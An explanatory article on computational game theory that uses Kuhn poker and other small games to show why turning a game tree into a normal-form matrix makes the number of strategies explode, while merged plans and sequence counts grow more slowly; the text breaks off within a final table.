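# Why converting a sequential game to normal form makes exact equilibrium computation explode

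## Game trees, information sets and equilibrium

Game theorists have two standard ways of writing down a game played in turns, such as chess, poker or a negotiation. The extensive form is a tree that lays out every possible move in order. The normal form is a matrix in which each player picks a complete plan before play begins, and each cell holds the payoffs from one pair of plans. Both forms have the same equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. But the matrix can be exponentially larger than the tree, so a method that finds equilibria quickly relative to the size of the matrix may still be impractical for a game with a small tree.

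Poker is the usual example because its players act in turn and hide their cards. In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced the game to three cards and a single bet in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, making it small enough to solve by hand. Game theorists now call this version Kuhn poker.

### The rules and the tree of Kuhn poker

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Two players each ante 1 unit and receive one private card. The third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks, adding no money, or bets 1 more unit. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet. After a check, player 2 can check or bet 1 unit, and if player 2 bets, player 1 must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. There are five possible betting sequences.

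| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | player 2 wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

In a game tree, each node is a position and each edge leading out of it is a move. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, where the players receive their payoffs. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) assigns moves that no player makes, such as the deal of the cards, to a fictitious chance player who acts with fixed and known probabilities. In Kuhn poker, the root is a chance node with six edges, one for each way of dealing one card to each of two players from a three-card deck, each with probability 1/6.

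Each deal is followed by the same nine nodes. Four are decision nodes: player 1's opening move, player 2's reply to a check, player 2's reply to a bet, and player 1's reply after a check and a bet. The other five are leaves, one for each course of play in the table. The six deals together have 24 decision nodes and 30 leaves, and the root brings the total to 55 nodes.

Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins what the other loses. Each leaf therefore needs only player 1's payoff, since player 2's is its negative.

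### Information sets and perfect recall

The players do not see every card that the tree shows. Player 1, holding the queen, cannot tell whether player 2 has the jack or the king. The nodes for these two cases therefore form one information set, a group of decision nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player has the same moves at every node in the set and must choose among them in the same way at each one.

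Player 1 has six information sets in Kuhn poker, three for the opening move (one per card) and three for the reply to a bet after checking. Player 2 also has six, one for each combination of card and Player 1's opening move (check or bet). Each of the twelve sets contains two nodes, so the game has 24 decision nodes.

Information sets can represent hidden moves as well as hidden cards. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, uses them to model a penalty kick as a game tree. The keeper jumps first, and the kicker's two nodes form one information set, so the kicker has to shoot without knowing which way the keeper went. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every information set has a single node.

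Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they once knew or did. In the tree, this requires all nodes in a player's information set to follow the same earlier moves by that player, made at the same information sets. For example, when player 1 holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet, the information set contains two nodes that differ in player 2's card. At both nodes player 1 has seen the queen and checked, so the set satisfies the condition.

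Strass's smallest example of a game without perfect recall has one player, who chooses left or right and then chooses again without knowing the first choice. The second information set contains one node that follows "left" and another that follows "right", so the player's own earlier choices differ between its nodes. Kuhn poker would also lose perfect recall if player 1 forgot the card after checking, because checking with a jack and checking with a king happen at different information sets. This kind of forgetting causes problems for the methods for computing equilibria, as a later section explains.

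### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A pure strategy fixes in advance one choice at every information set a player has. In Kuhn poker, a pure strategy for player 2 specifies what to do with each of the three cards after a check and after a bet. That makes six choices, although any single hand uses only one of them. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy at random before the game and follows it.

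Kuhn found an optimal mixed strategy for player 2 that uses just three plans, each with probability 1/3. All three plans bet the king after a check and call with it after a bet. One of them is otherwise passive, checking or folding whenever it holds a jack or a queen. Another differs only in calling a bet with the queen, and the remaining one differs from the passive plan only in betting the jack after a check, which is a bluff. Over many hands player 2 therefore bluffs with a third of the jacks that get the opportunity and calls with a third of the queens that face a bet. (A player can also randomise separately at each information set, which is a behaviour strategy.)

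A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a fixed strategy of the opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. One way for player 1 to form an equilibrium with player 2's strategy is to check every card at first. When facing a bet, player 1 then folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen one time in three. Player 1's expected payoffs under this pair are as follows.

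| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | What happens | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Q | both check | −1 |
| J | K | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Q | J | player 2 bluffs one time in three; player 1 calls a third of the bluffs | 2/3 |
| Q | K | player 2 bets; player 1 calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| K | J | player 2 bluffs one time in three; player 1 calls | 4/3 |
| K | Q | both check | 1 |

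The six payoffs add up to −1/3, and each deal has probability 1/6, so player 1 loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to player 1 being forced to take the initiative.

A result due to John Nash can be used to confirm that this is an equilibrium. As von Stengel (1999) states it for matrix games in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it plays with positive probability is itself a best response. Player 1 may therefore randomise between calling and folding with the queen only if both do equally well, and they do. Player 2 bets every king but only a third of the jacks, so three out of four bets come from a king. In every four bets, calling wins 2 once and loses 2 three times, an average of −1, and folding also loses 1.

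Player 1 cannot gain by bluffing with the jack either. Against a queen the bluff breaks even, because player 2 folds two-thirds of the time and calls one-third. Against a king it loses 2. The average is −1, the same as for checking and folding. Similar calculations confirm the equilibrium strategies for player 1's other hands and for player 2. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies. Player 1 can open by betting with the king with any probability γ, as long as player 1 bets with the jack with probability γ/3 and calls with the queen with probability (γ + 1)/3. The strategy in the table is the case γ = 0.

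All of these equilibria give player 1 an average payoff of −1/18. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average whatever the opponent does.

### Why solving the last moves first fails when cards are hidden

If all cards were face up, Kuhn poker would be easy to solve by backward induction, which means working from the leaves of the game tree to the root. Suppose player 1 has the queen and player 2 the king. The last possible decision is player 1's reply to a bet after checking. Folding (−1) beats calling (−2), so one can replace that node with −1. One step up, player 2 wins 1 after a check, whether or not player 2 bets. After an opening bet, player 2 would call and win 2. Player 1 therefore checks and loses 1. In all six deals, the holder of the higher card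 wins exactly 1, and the face-up game is worth 0 to both players.

The procedure works because the best move at a node depends only on what lies below that node, so a subtree's value, once computed, holds no matter how play got there. Checkers programs used this to solve the whole game by splitting it into smaller independent parts.

Backward induction fails when cards are hidden. Player 1, holding the queen and facing a bet, would call if player 2 had the jack, winning 2, and fold if player 2 had the king, since calling would lose 2. But both nodes are in the same information set, so player 1 has to play the same way at each. The right choice depends on how likely each node is. If player 2 always bets the king and bets the jack with probability *b*, the chance that a bet comes from a jack is *b*/(1 + *b*), and calling beats folding only when this exceeds 1/4, or when *b* is greater than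 1/3. But *b* belongs to a move higher up the tree, which backward induction has not reached yet. Solving for *b* first does not work either, because whether a bluff is profitable depends on how often player 1 calls.

The best strategy in the last part of a game can depend on other parts of the tree, not only on the odds at the start of that part. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a small game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which is worth 0.50 on heads and −0.50 on tails, or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

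If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells on heads, plays on tails, and averages 0.75. Always guessing tails holds player 1 to 0.25. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth 0.50 to player 1 on heads and −0.50 on tails, the same as selling, and player 1 averages 0. If the two selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged. Player 2's best strategy therefore depends on the price of an option that player 1 has already turned down by the time player 2 moves.

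Backward induction still helps on any subtree that doesn't split an information set, because that subtree is itself a game. In Kuhn poker the only such subtree is the entire tree, so a solution method has to consider all the moves together.

### Exact and approximate equilibria

In an exact equilibrium neither player can gain by deviating, while in an approximate one, or ε-equilibrium, neither can gain more than a small amount ε. Brown and Sandholm use a related measure, exploitability, for a single strategy in a zero-sum game. It is how much worse the strategy does against a best-responding opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

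In Kuhn poker, if player 2 never bluffs but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, player 1 can safely fold every queen to a bet and open with a bet on every king. Player 1 then wins 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18, so player 2's exploitability is 1/9. If player 2 instead rounds the equilibrium strategy's two 1/3 probabilities to 0.33, player 1's best response still loses, but by about 0.0533 per hand rather than 0.0556. That exploitability of 1/450 would be negligible in most card games, but the rounded strategy is not part of any exact equilibrium.

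When an equilibrium probability is 1/3, an exact solver must return that fraction, not a decimal approximation. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, applies this standard to a stricter kind of equilibrium. The algorithm outputs every probability as an exact fraction, and Ganzfried measures its running time against the size of the game tree, not the normal form, which can be much larger.

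According to von Stengel, the standard way to find an equilibrium of a game tree was for a long time to convert it into a matrix with a row for each pure strategy of one player and a column for each pure strategy of the other. Any algorithm for matrix games could then, in principle, find an equilibrium.

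## Turning the tree into one matrix

To build this matrix, one lists each player's information sets and the choices available at each. For each player, every combination of one choice per information set is a pure strategy and gets its own row or column. Chance gets no rows or columns because the rules fix its probabilities.

Once the row's plan and the column's plan are fixed, each possible outcome of chance leads to exactly one leaf. The cell holds the average of the payoffs at those leaves, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. In a zero-sum game, both cells and leaves need to list only player 1's payoff.

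Von Stengel defines the Nash equilibria of a game tree as the equilibria of this matrix. A player who deviates somewhere in the tree switches to another plan or mixture of plans, and every plan has a row or column.

### The number of plans

The choices at different information sets combine freely, so the number of a player's pure strategies is a product:

number of pure strategies = (choices at set 1) × (choices at set 2) × … × (choices at the last set)

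A player with *k* information sets, each with at least two choices, has at least 2^*k* pure strategies. In a small example from von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, player 1 has three information sets with two choices each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. Player 2 has one set with four choices and two sets with two choices each, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. The tree has 12 leaves, but the matrix has 8 × 16 = 128 cells.

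In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two choices at each. Each player therefore has 2^6 = 64 pure strategies, and the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. *Kuhn Poker Description*, a worked example for the game theory software gtree, gives the same figures. The tree has only 30 leaves, and every cell in the matrix is an average of six of their payoffs.

### One cell of the Kuhn poker matrix

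Suppose both players plan to bet and call only with the king. Player 1 then opens with a bet when holding the king, checks with the other two cards, and folds them if player 2 bets. Player 2 bets the king after a check and calls with it after a bet. With any other card, player 2 checks after a check and folds after a bet.

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | What happens | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
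| J | Q | both check | −1 |
| J | K | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Q | J | both check | 1 |
| Q | K | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| K | J | bet, fold | 1 |
| K | Q | bet, fold | 1 |

The six payoffs add up to 0, so the cell holds 0.

If player 2 also bluffs by betting the jack after a check, the result changes only when player 1 holds the queen and player 2 holds the jack. Player 1 then folds and loses 1 instead of winning 1, so the total falls to −2 and the new cell holds −1/3. This cell is in the same row as the cell for the original pair of plans, and their columns differ in a single choice.

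Player 1's plan must also include whether to call or fold with the king after checking and facing a bet, even though this plan never checks the king. A plan that differs only by folding there earns the same payoff in all 64 columns. The matrix therefore has duplicate rows, which the next section merges.

### Solving the matrix with a linear program

Once the game is a matrix, finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a linear program. Let *aᵢⱼ* be player 1's payoff in row *i* and column *j*, and let player 1 play row *i* with probability *xᵢ*. Against column *j* player 1 earns Σᵢ *xᵢaᵢⱼ* on average. Player 1 wants the lowest of these column averages to be as high as possible. It is enough to look at single columns, because a mixture of columns gives an average of what the columns give and so cannot push player 1 below the lowest of them. Calling the guaranteed amount *v*, player 1 solves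 the following problem:

maximise *v*, subject to Σᵢ *xᵢaᵢⱼ* ≥ *v* for every column *j*, Σᵢ *xᵢ* = 1, and *xᵢ* ≥ 0 for every row *i*

Player 2 chooses column probabilities *yⱼ* to make player 1's best row as poor as possible:

minimise *u*, subject to Σⱼ *aᵢⱼyⱼ* ≤ *u* for every row *i*, Σⱼ *yⱼ* = 1, and *yⱼ* ≥ 0 for every column *j*

Each of these programs is the dual of the other, a partner problem built from the same numbers. Player 1 can never guarantee more than player 2 can hold player 1 to, so *v* is at most *u* for any choices that satisfy the constraints. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best *v* and the best *u* are equal, and this common value is the value of the game. Von Stengel shows that *x* and *y* form an equilibrium exactly when each is optimal in its own program. John von Neumann and George Dantzig noted this connection between games and linear programming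 in the late 1940s.

For Kuhn poker, player 1's linear program has 65 variables (64 probabilities and *v*), 64 inequalities and one equation. Kuhn made the matrix small enough to solve by hand by discarding plans that some other plan always matches or beats. A player never needs to call with the jack or fold the king to a bet. Once plans that do so are removed, player 1 never needs to open by betting with the queen, and player 2 never needs to bet the queen after a check. Removing these plans too leaves a matrix with eight rows and four columns.

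In the equilibrium strategy from the previous section where player 1 checks every card, player 1 mixes two of the eight rows. These rows differ only in whether player 1 calls a bet with the queen. Each entry in the table below is the sum of the payoffs over the six deals, so the corresponding matrix cell is one sixth of it.

| Player 1's plan | Probability | Player 2 bets and calls only with K | Player 2 also calls with Q | Player 2 also bluffs with J | Player 2 does both |
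|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fold Q to a bet | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| call with Q | 1/3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| average | | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Under player 1's strategy, every column has an expected total of −1/3 over the six deals, or −1/18 per hand, so player 1 can guarantee *v* = −1/18. Player 2's equilibrium strategy puts probability 1/3 on each of the first three columns. The row that folds the queen then averages (0 + 0 − 1)/3 = −1/3, and the row that calls with it averages (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3. The other six rows of Kuhn's small matrix also average −1/3, so player 2 can hold player 1 to *u* = −1/18. Because *v* = *u*, both strategies are optimal.

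A general solver cannot use intuition about poker to shrink the matrix first, so it takes the whole matrix as input. Some algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the program's size, and they can return exact fractions when all the payoffs are fractions. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that linear programs can handle many thousands of pure strategies, but that a few dozen decision points already make the method impractical.

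### Why the plans multiply

The reason is easiest to see in a game where a single player moves once. Chance draws one of *m* cards, the player looks at it and picks one of two actions, and the game ends. The tree has a root, *m* decision nodes and 2*m* leaves, for a total of 3*m* + 1 nodes. The player has *m* information sets, one per card, and a plan specifies one of the two actions at each, so there are 2^*m* plans. If the game has an opponent who never moves, that opponent has one plan, to do nothing, so the matrix is a single column with 2^*m* cells.

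| Cards (*m*) | Nodes in the tree | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 61 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 151 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 |

A game tree with 151 nodes fits on a sheet of paper, but its matrix would take about 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) at eight bytes per cell.

Adding one card to the deck adds three nodes to the tree, a decision node and its two leaves, but it doubles the number of plans, because each old plan can be combined with either action on the new card. Only one card comes up in any play of the game, but a plan is made before the draw, so it has to include an action for every card that might come up. The tree lists the consequences of each card once, so its size grows with the sum of the sizes of its mutually exclusive branches, while the number of plans is the product of the numbers of plans for each branch.

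The number of plans depends on what the player can see, even if every node and payoff stays the same. If the card stays face down, all *m* decision nodes belong to one information set and the player has two plans, whatever the size of the deck. If the player sees only whether the card is red or black, there are two information sets and four plans. With 50 cards, the tree has 151 nodes in all three versions, but a player who sees the exact card has about 10^15 plans.

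Hidden information does not cause the explosion. The player in the one-decision game sees everything, and hiding the card makes the matrix smaller. Hidden cards matter because they rule out backward induction, which gave game theorists a reason to build the matrix.

Information sets like the *m* sets here are parallel, meaning that they follow the same earlier moves by the player (in this case none) and differ only in what the player has learned. This can be a chance draw or a move by the opponent. In von Stengel's lecture version, the opponent opens with one of *ℓ* moves, which the player sees, and the player has 2^*ℓ* plans. All six of player 2's information sets in Kuhn poker are parallel, since player 2 has made no earlier move at any of them. The six sets arise from player 2's three possible cards and player 1's two possible opening moves.

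### Larger decks and larger games

Koller and Pfeffer extend Kuhn poker to a deck of *n* cards in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*. There are *n*(*n* − 1) deals with nine nodes after each, so the tree has 9*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 nodes. Each player has two information sets per card and therefore 4^*n* plans. Merging duplicates reduces player 1's count to 3^*n*, but player 2's stays at 4^*n*.

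| Cards (*n*) | Nodes in the tree | Plans per player | Cells in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 181 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 811 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 13 | 1,405 | 67,108,864 | about 4.5 × 10^15 |

With a single suit of 13 cards, the matrix has already outgrown that of the 50-card example.

In the card game, a tree with *N* nodes corresponds to a deck of about √*N*/3 cards, so the number of plans grows roughly as 2 to the power of two thirds of √*N*. That is faster than any polynomial in *N* but slower than in the one-decision game, where the exponent is proportional to *N*. The product formula makes the number of plans exponential in the number of information sets, but how fast it grows with the size of the tree depends on the game. In *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman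 (2002) regard a number of information sets proportional to the number of nodes as typical. Card games have proportionally fewer information sets when each one contains many nodes, one for every hand the opponent might have.

The matrix is still too large to be practical for these games. Leduc hold'em is a small poker game that researchers use for testing, with six cards, two betting rounds and at most two bets. It has 288 information sets in total, so even two choices at each would give 2^288, or about 5 × 10^86, pairs of plans, each with its own cell. Bowling and colleagues put the number of deterministic strategies at over 10^86 and call the game intractable by this method.

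### Polynomial in the matrix, exponential in the tree

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of its input. Von Stengel and colleagues measure the size of a game tree by the amount of data needed to specify it, which is proportional to the number of nodes. A linear programming solver is efficient when its input is the matrix. Whether it is also efficient for a game given as a tree depends on how its running time grows with the size of the tree.

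Suppose a solver needs *S*³ steps for a matrix with *S* cells. In the one-decision game with *m* cards, *S* is 2^*m*, so the solver needs 2^(3*m*) steps. The tree has *N* = 3*m* + 1 nodes, so this is 2^(*N* − 1) steps. That is about a billion steps for the 10-card game, which has 31 nodes, and about 10^18 for the 20-card game, which has 61. The running time is exponential in *N*, even though it is polynomial in *S*, because *S* grows exponentially with *N*.

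A faster solver would help very little. Even a solver that looked at each cell only once would take 2^*m* steps, which is more than 10^15 for the 50-card game, and every cell would have to be computed before it could start. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cards.

The one-decision game is still easy to solve. The player needs only 50 comparisons, one for each card, to find the action with the larger payoff. The matrix has about a million billion cells, but each is an average of 50 of the game's 100 payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the draw, so the matrix contains no information that the tree does not. The exponential growth comes from writing the game in this format, and a method that avoids the format may avoid the growth.

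The example has a limit, because comparing payoffs card by card is backward induction, which fails in Kuhn poker. A game could in principle have an enormous matrix and also be hard to solve by every other method. The number of plans alone does not determine whether a game is hard, since a very easy game can have just as many. Two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, including Kuhn poker, can be solved without the matrix by a linear program that grows only in proportion to the tree.

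## Merging duplicate plans and why the count still explodes

The Kuhn poker matrix has duplicate rows because some plans include choices for situations they prevent. Merging all plans that differ only at information sets ruled out by the player's own earlier choices gives the reduced normal form.

This leaves player 1 with three ways to play each card: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call. Player 1 chooses independently for each card, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans instead of 64. The merged row for betting all three cards stands for eight full plans, because there are 2 × 2 × 2 ways to fill in the three replies that never come up.

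Player 2 still has 64 plans, because no choice by player 2 rules out any of the six information sets. The reduced matrix has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells, down from 4,096.

Merging is safe for a solver because duplicate rows give the same payoffs in every column. A player who mixes several duplicates can put their combined probability on one of those rows without changing anyone's expected payoff. An equilibrium of the reduced matrix is also an equilibrium of the full one, since each removed row gives the same payoffs as a row that remains.

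Kuhn reduced the matrix further, to eight rows and four columns, by comparing payoffs, whereas merging uses only the structure of the tree.

### Duplicates from the tree and duplicates from the payoffs

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* illustrates merging with a short game in which player 1, then player 2, then player 1 again chooses to stop or continue. The game ends as soon as someone stops. Player 1 has two decisions and therefore four full plans.

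| Player 1's plan | Player 2 plans to stop | Player 2 plans to continue |
|---|---|---|
| stop, stop | player 1 stops at once | player 1 stops at once |
| stop, continue | player 1 stops at once | player 1 stops at once |
| continue, stop | player 2 stops | player 1 stops at the last move |
| continue, continue | player 2 stops | nobody stops |

The top two rows are identical because, against each plan of player 2, both lead to the same leaf. Merging them leaves three plans. Some authors instead merge any two plans that earn the same payoffs against every plan of the opponent. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out that this definition also merges plans that lead to different leaves whose payoffs happen to be equal. The counts below use the definition based on leaves, which depends only on the rules of the game. In Kuhn poker both definitions give the same counts, because the payoffs create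 no further duplicates among the 27 rows or the 64 columns.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also show that the reduced matrix need not be the full matrix of any tree. Suppose some tree had exactly the three remaining rows and two columns. A player with two decision nodes would have at least four plans, so each player must have just one node. If player 1 moves first, the tree has only four leaves, so two of player 1's three choices must end the game immediately. That would require two rows with the same result in both columns, and there is only one. If player 2 moves first, one of player 2's choices must end the game, which would give one column the same result in every row, and no column has this property. Merging therefore shortens the list of plans without producing a smaller game tree, and the original tree is still needed to link rows to moves.

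### A recursion for the number of reduced plans

Sequences make it possible to count the reduced plans without listing them. A sequence is the list of one player's choices on the path from the root to a node, and it is empty if the player has not yet made a choice. With perfect recall, each information set directly follows exactly one sequence of the player who moves there.

Let R(*s*) be the number of ways to plan the rest of the game after sequence *s*. If the player has no more information sets after *s*, then R(*s*) = 1. Otherwise, a reduced plan needs one choice at each information set that directly follows *s*, and then a plan for whatever can come after that choice. At each of these sets, we add up the number of plans that can follow each choice, because the player picks only one choice. We then multiply these sums across the sets, because the plan has to cover all of them.

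R(*s*) = (sum of R over the choices at set 1) × … × (sum of R over the choices at the last set)

Here R of a choice means R of the sequence *s* extended by that choice. The number of reduced plans in the whole game is R of the empty sequence.

In Kuhn poker, if player 1 checks the jack, one information set can follow, with two choices and nothing after them, so R = 1 + 1 = 2. If player 1 bets the jack, R = 1. The opening set for the jack therefore contributes 2 + 1 = 3. The opening sets for the queen and king also contribute 3 each, so the product is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. For player 2, six sets follow the empty sequence and each contributes 2, so the product is 2^6 = 64.

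Replacing the product with a sum and adding one gives the number of sequences instead. Let S(*s*) be the number of sequences that begin with *s*, including *s* itself.

S(*s*) = 1 + (sum of S over the choices at set 1) + … + (sum of S over the choices at the last set)

In Kuhn poker, player 1 has 1 + 3 × (3 + 1) = 13 sequences and player 2 has 1 + 6 × 2 = 13. Because the counts are added across information sets, the arrangement of the sets doesn't matter, and a player always has one sequence for each of their own choices in the game, plus the empty sequence.

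The number of reduced plans depends heavily on how a player's information sets are arranged. Both players in Kuhn poker have six information sets with two choices each, but one has 27 reduced plans and the other has 64. If a player's six sets followed one another in a single line, as in the stopping game, that player would have only 7.

The same recursion applies to another small game, from Farina's notes, in which player 1 first chooses between two moves. One move leads to one of two information sets, depending on what the opponent does, and each set has two choices. The other move leads to a single information set with three choices. Player 1 has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 full plans but only 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 reduced plans, and 10 sequences.

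*Game Theory Explorer* (2014), a paper on software for drawing and solving games, contains another example. Player 1 opens with one of four moves, and player 2 sees which. One opening ends the game. After two of the others, player 2 chooses once between two moves. After the remaining one, player 2 chooses between two moves, one of which leads to a further choice between two, so that branch has three plans. Player 2 therefore has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 reduced plans instead of 16. Player 1 has one later decision, after one of the openings, and learns nothing about player 2's moves before making it. Player 1 therefore has 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 reduced plans instead of 8, one for each complete sequence of moves player 1 can play. Merging the duplicates shrinks the matrix from 128 cells to 60.

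### Why parallel information sets cause the growth

Player 1's five plans in that game follow a general rule. If a player has no parallel information sets, at most one set directly follows any sequence. Every product in the recursion then has a single factor, so the recursion only adds. The number of plans therefore equals the number of complete sequences, those after which the player has no further decision. Each complete sequence ends in a different place in the tree, so there are at most as many as there are nodes. The exact count is one plus the sum of (number of choices − 1) over the player's information sets.

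In a longer version of the stopping game, the two players could alternate, with 50 decisions each. The tree has 100 decision nodes and 101 leaves. Each player has 2^50 full plans, about 10^15, but only 51 reduced plans, since a player either stops at one of the 50 decisions or never stops. The reduced matrix has 2,601 cells.

The one-decision game with 50 cards from the previous section also has 2^50 full plans, but merging removes none of them. All 50 information sets follow the empty sequence, so the recursion multiplies 50 twos together. The two games differ only in whether the player's own choices or the draw of the card determines which set comes up.

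von Stengel states the general point: merging cannot remove any combination of choices at parallel information sets. If *p* parallel sets follow the same sequence, the player has at least 2^*p* reduced plans, however small the rest of the tree. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, likewise tie the remaining exponential growth to the number of parallel information sets.

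A proof in *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) uses a construction that makes the multiplication easy to see. The construction starts near the bottom of a player's decisions and replaces all the parallel information sets that follow one choice with a single set, whose options are all the combinations of choices at the old sets. It repeats this step further up until one set is left, and its options are the reduced plans. For player 2 in Kuhn poker, a single step is enough, turning six sets with two options each into one set with 64.

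A few parallel sets don't make the count explode. If a player makes one observation at the start, with two possible results, and learns nothing afterwards, the number of reduced plans is the product of two counts that each grow at most linearly with the number of nodes, so it is at most quadratic. The count explodes only when many parallel sets follow one sequence, as in the card game, or when new ones keep appearing as the game goes on.

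In a small enough game there can be fewer reduced plans than sequences, as in Farina's example with 7 plans and 10 sequences. Hou and colleagues counted the variables that a solver needs in randomly generated games. In the smallest of their three-player games, the version based on reduced plans had slightly fewer variables than the version based on sequences, but it had more in every larger game they tried.

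### Kuhn poker with a larger deck

In the *n*-card version of the game, each card multiplies player 1's number of reduced plans by 3 and player 2's by 4, giving 3^*n* and 4^*n* plans. Each player has 4*n* choices and so 4*n* + 1 sequences.

| Cards (*n*) | Nodes in the tree | Reduced plans, player 1 | Reduced plans, player 2 | Cells in the reduced matrix | Sequences per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
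| 3 | 55 | 27 | 64 | 1,728 | 13 |
| 5 | 181 | 243 | 1,024 | 248,832 | 21 |
| 10 | 811 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 | about 6.2 × 10^10 | 41 |
| 13 | 1,405 | 1,594,323 | 67,108,864 | about 1.07 × 10^14 | 53 |
| 52 | 23,869 | about 6.5 × 10^24 | about 2.0 × 10^31 | about 1.3 × 10^56 | 209 |

Ling and colleagues use a game of this kind, which they call one-card poker, as a test case and give 2^26 pure strategies per player, the full count for 13 cards before merging. Merging cuts player 1's count by a factor of 42, but the reduced matrix still takes up about 856 terabytes at eight bytes per cell.

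The saving grows with the deck. With *n* cards, the reduced matrix is smaller than the full one by a factor of (4/3)^*n*. For 52 cards that factor is about three million, which hardly helps because the reduced matrix still has 1.3 × 10^56 cells, down from about 4 × 10^62.

The game can still have a short solution. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives a formula for an equilibrium with any number of cards from three upwards. The paper does not prove the formula but checks it numerically for decks of 3 to 500 cards, and neither player's strategy had an exploitability above 10^−14. This check cannot rule out a smaller error, so it does not quite establish an exact equilibrium. With 500 cards, the tree has about 2.2 million nodes and the reduced matrix would have about 4 × 10^539 cells. But the formula applies only to this game, and a general solver has to work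 without one.

### Games in which each player learns the opponent's moves late

Merging duplicate plans helps little in Kuhn poker, because player 1 makes at most two decisions in a hand and player 2 makes one. von Stengel and colleagues chose a family of games in which merging helps much more. These games have no cards or other chance moves. The players take turns, starting with player 1, and every decision is a choice between left and right. Each player knows every earlier move except the opponent's most recent one. If the game lasts *L* moves, the tree has 2^*L* leaves and 2^(*L*+1) − 1 nodes. The payoffs are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, drawn separately for the two players.

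The game with nine moves has a tree of 1,023 nodes. Player 1 moves five times, after 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 earlier moves, and each time knows every earlier move except the most recent. That gives 1 + 2 + 8 + 32 + 128 = 171 information sets. Player 2 moves four times and has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 information sets. Each set has two choices, so the full matrix has 2^171 rows and 2^85 columns.

Merging removes many plans here, because whenever a player chooses left, the half of that player's remaining information sets that follow right becomes irrelevant. But the player eventually learns each move the opponent makes, and each one splits the player's next decision into two parallel information sets.

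To count the reduced plans, take a point in the game where a player has just moved and will learn one of the opponent's earlier moves before moving again. Two parallel information sets follow, each with two choices. If there are *a* reduced plans for the remaining moves after each choice, each set contributes 2*a* plans, and the two sets together give (2*a*)^2. The sequence counts for the four choices add, so if *b* sequences begin with each choice, the total is 1 + 4*b*.

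| Own moves still to come | Reduced plans | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (2 × 1)^2 = 4 | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (2 × 4)^2 = 64 | 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 |
| 3 | (2 × 64)^2 = 16,384 | 1 + 4 × 21 = 85 |

In the nine-move game, player 2 first chooses between two moves, knowing nothing about player 1, and then has three more moves. This gives 2 × 16,384 = 32,768 reduced plans. Player 1 also starts by choosing between two moves and still knows nothing about player 2 at the next decision, so that decision is a single information set. Three moves remain after it, which gives 2 × 2 × 16,384 = 65,536 reduced plans. Both counts match the formulas of von Stengel and colleagues, 2^(2^(*I*−1)) for a player 1 who moves *I* times and 2^(2^*J*−1) for a player 2 who moves *J* times. The same steps give 1 + 2 × 85 = 171 sequences for player 2 and 1 + 2 × 171 = 343 for player 1.

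| Moves (*L*) | Nodes | Full plans (player 1 × player 2) | Reduced plans (player 1 × player 2) | Sequences (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 2^3 × 2^1 | 4 × 2 | 7, 3 |
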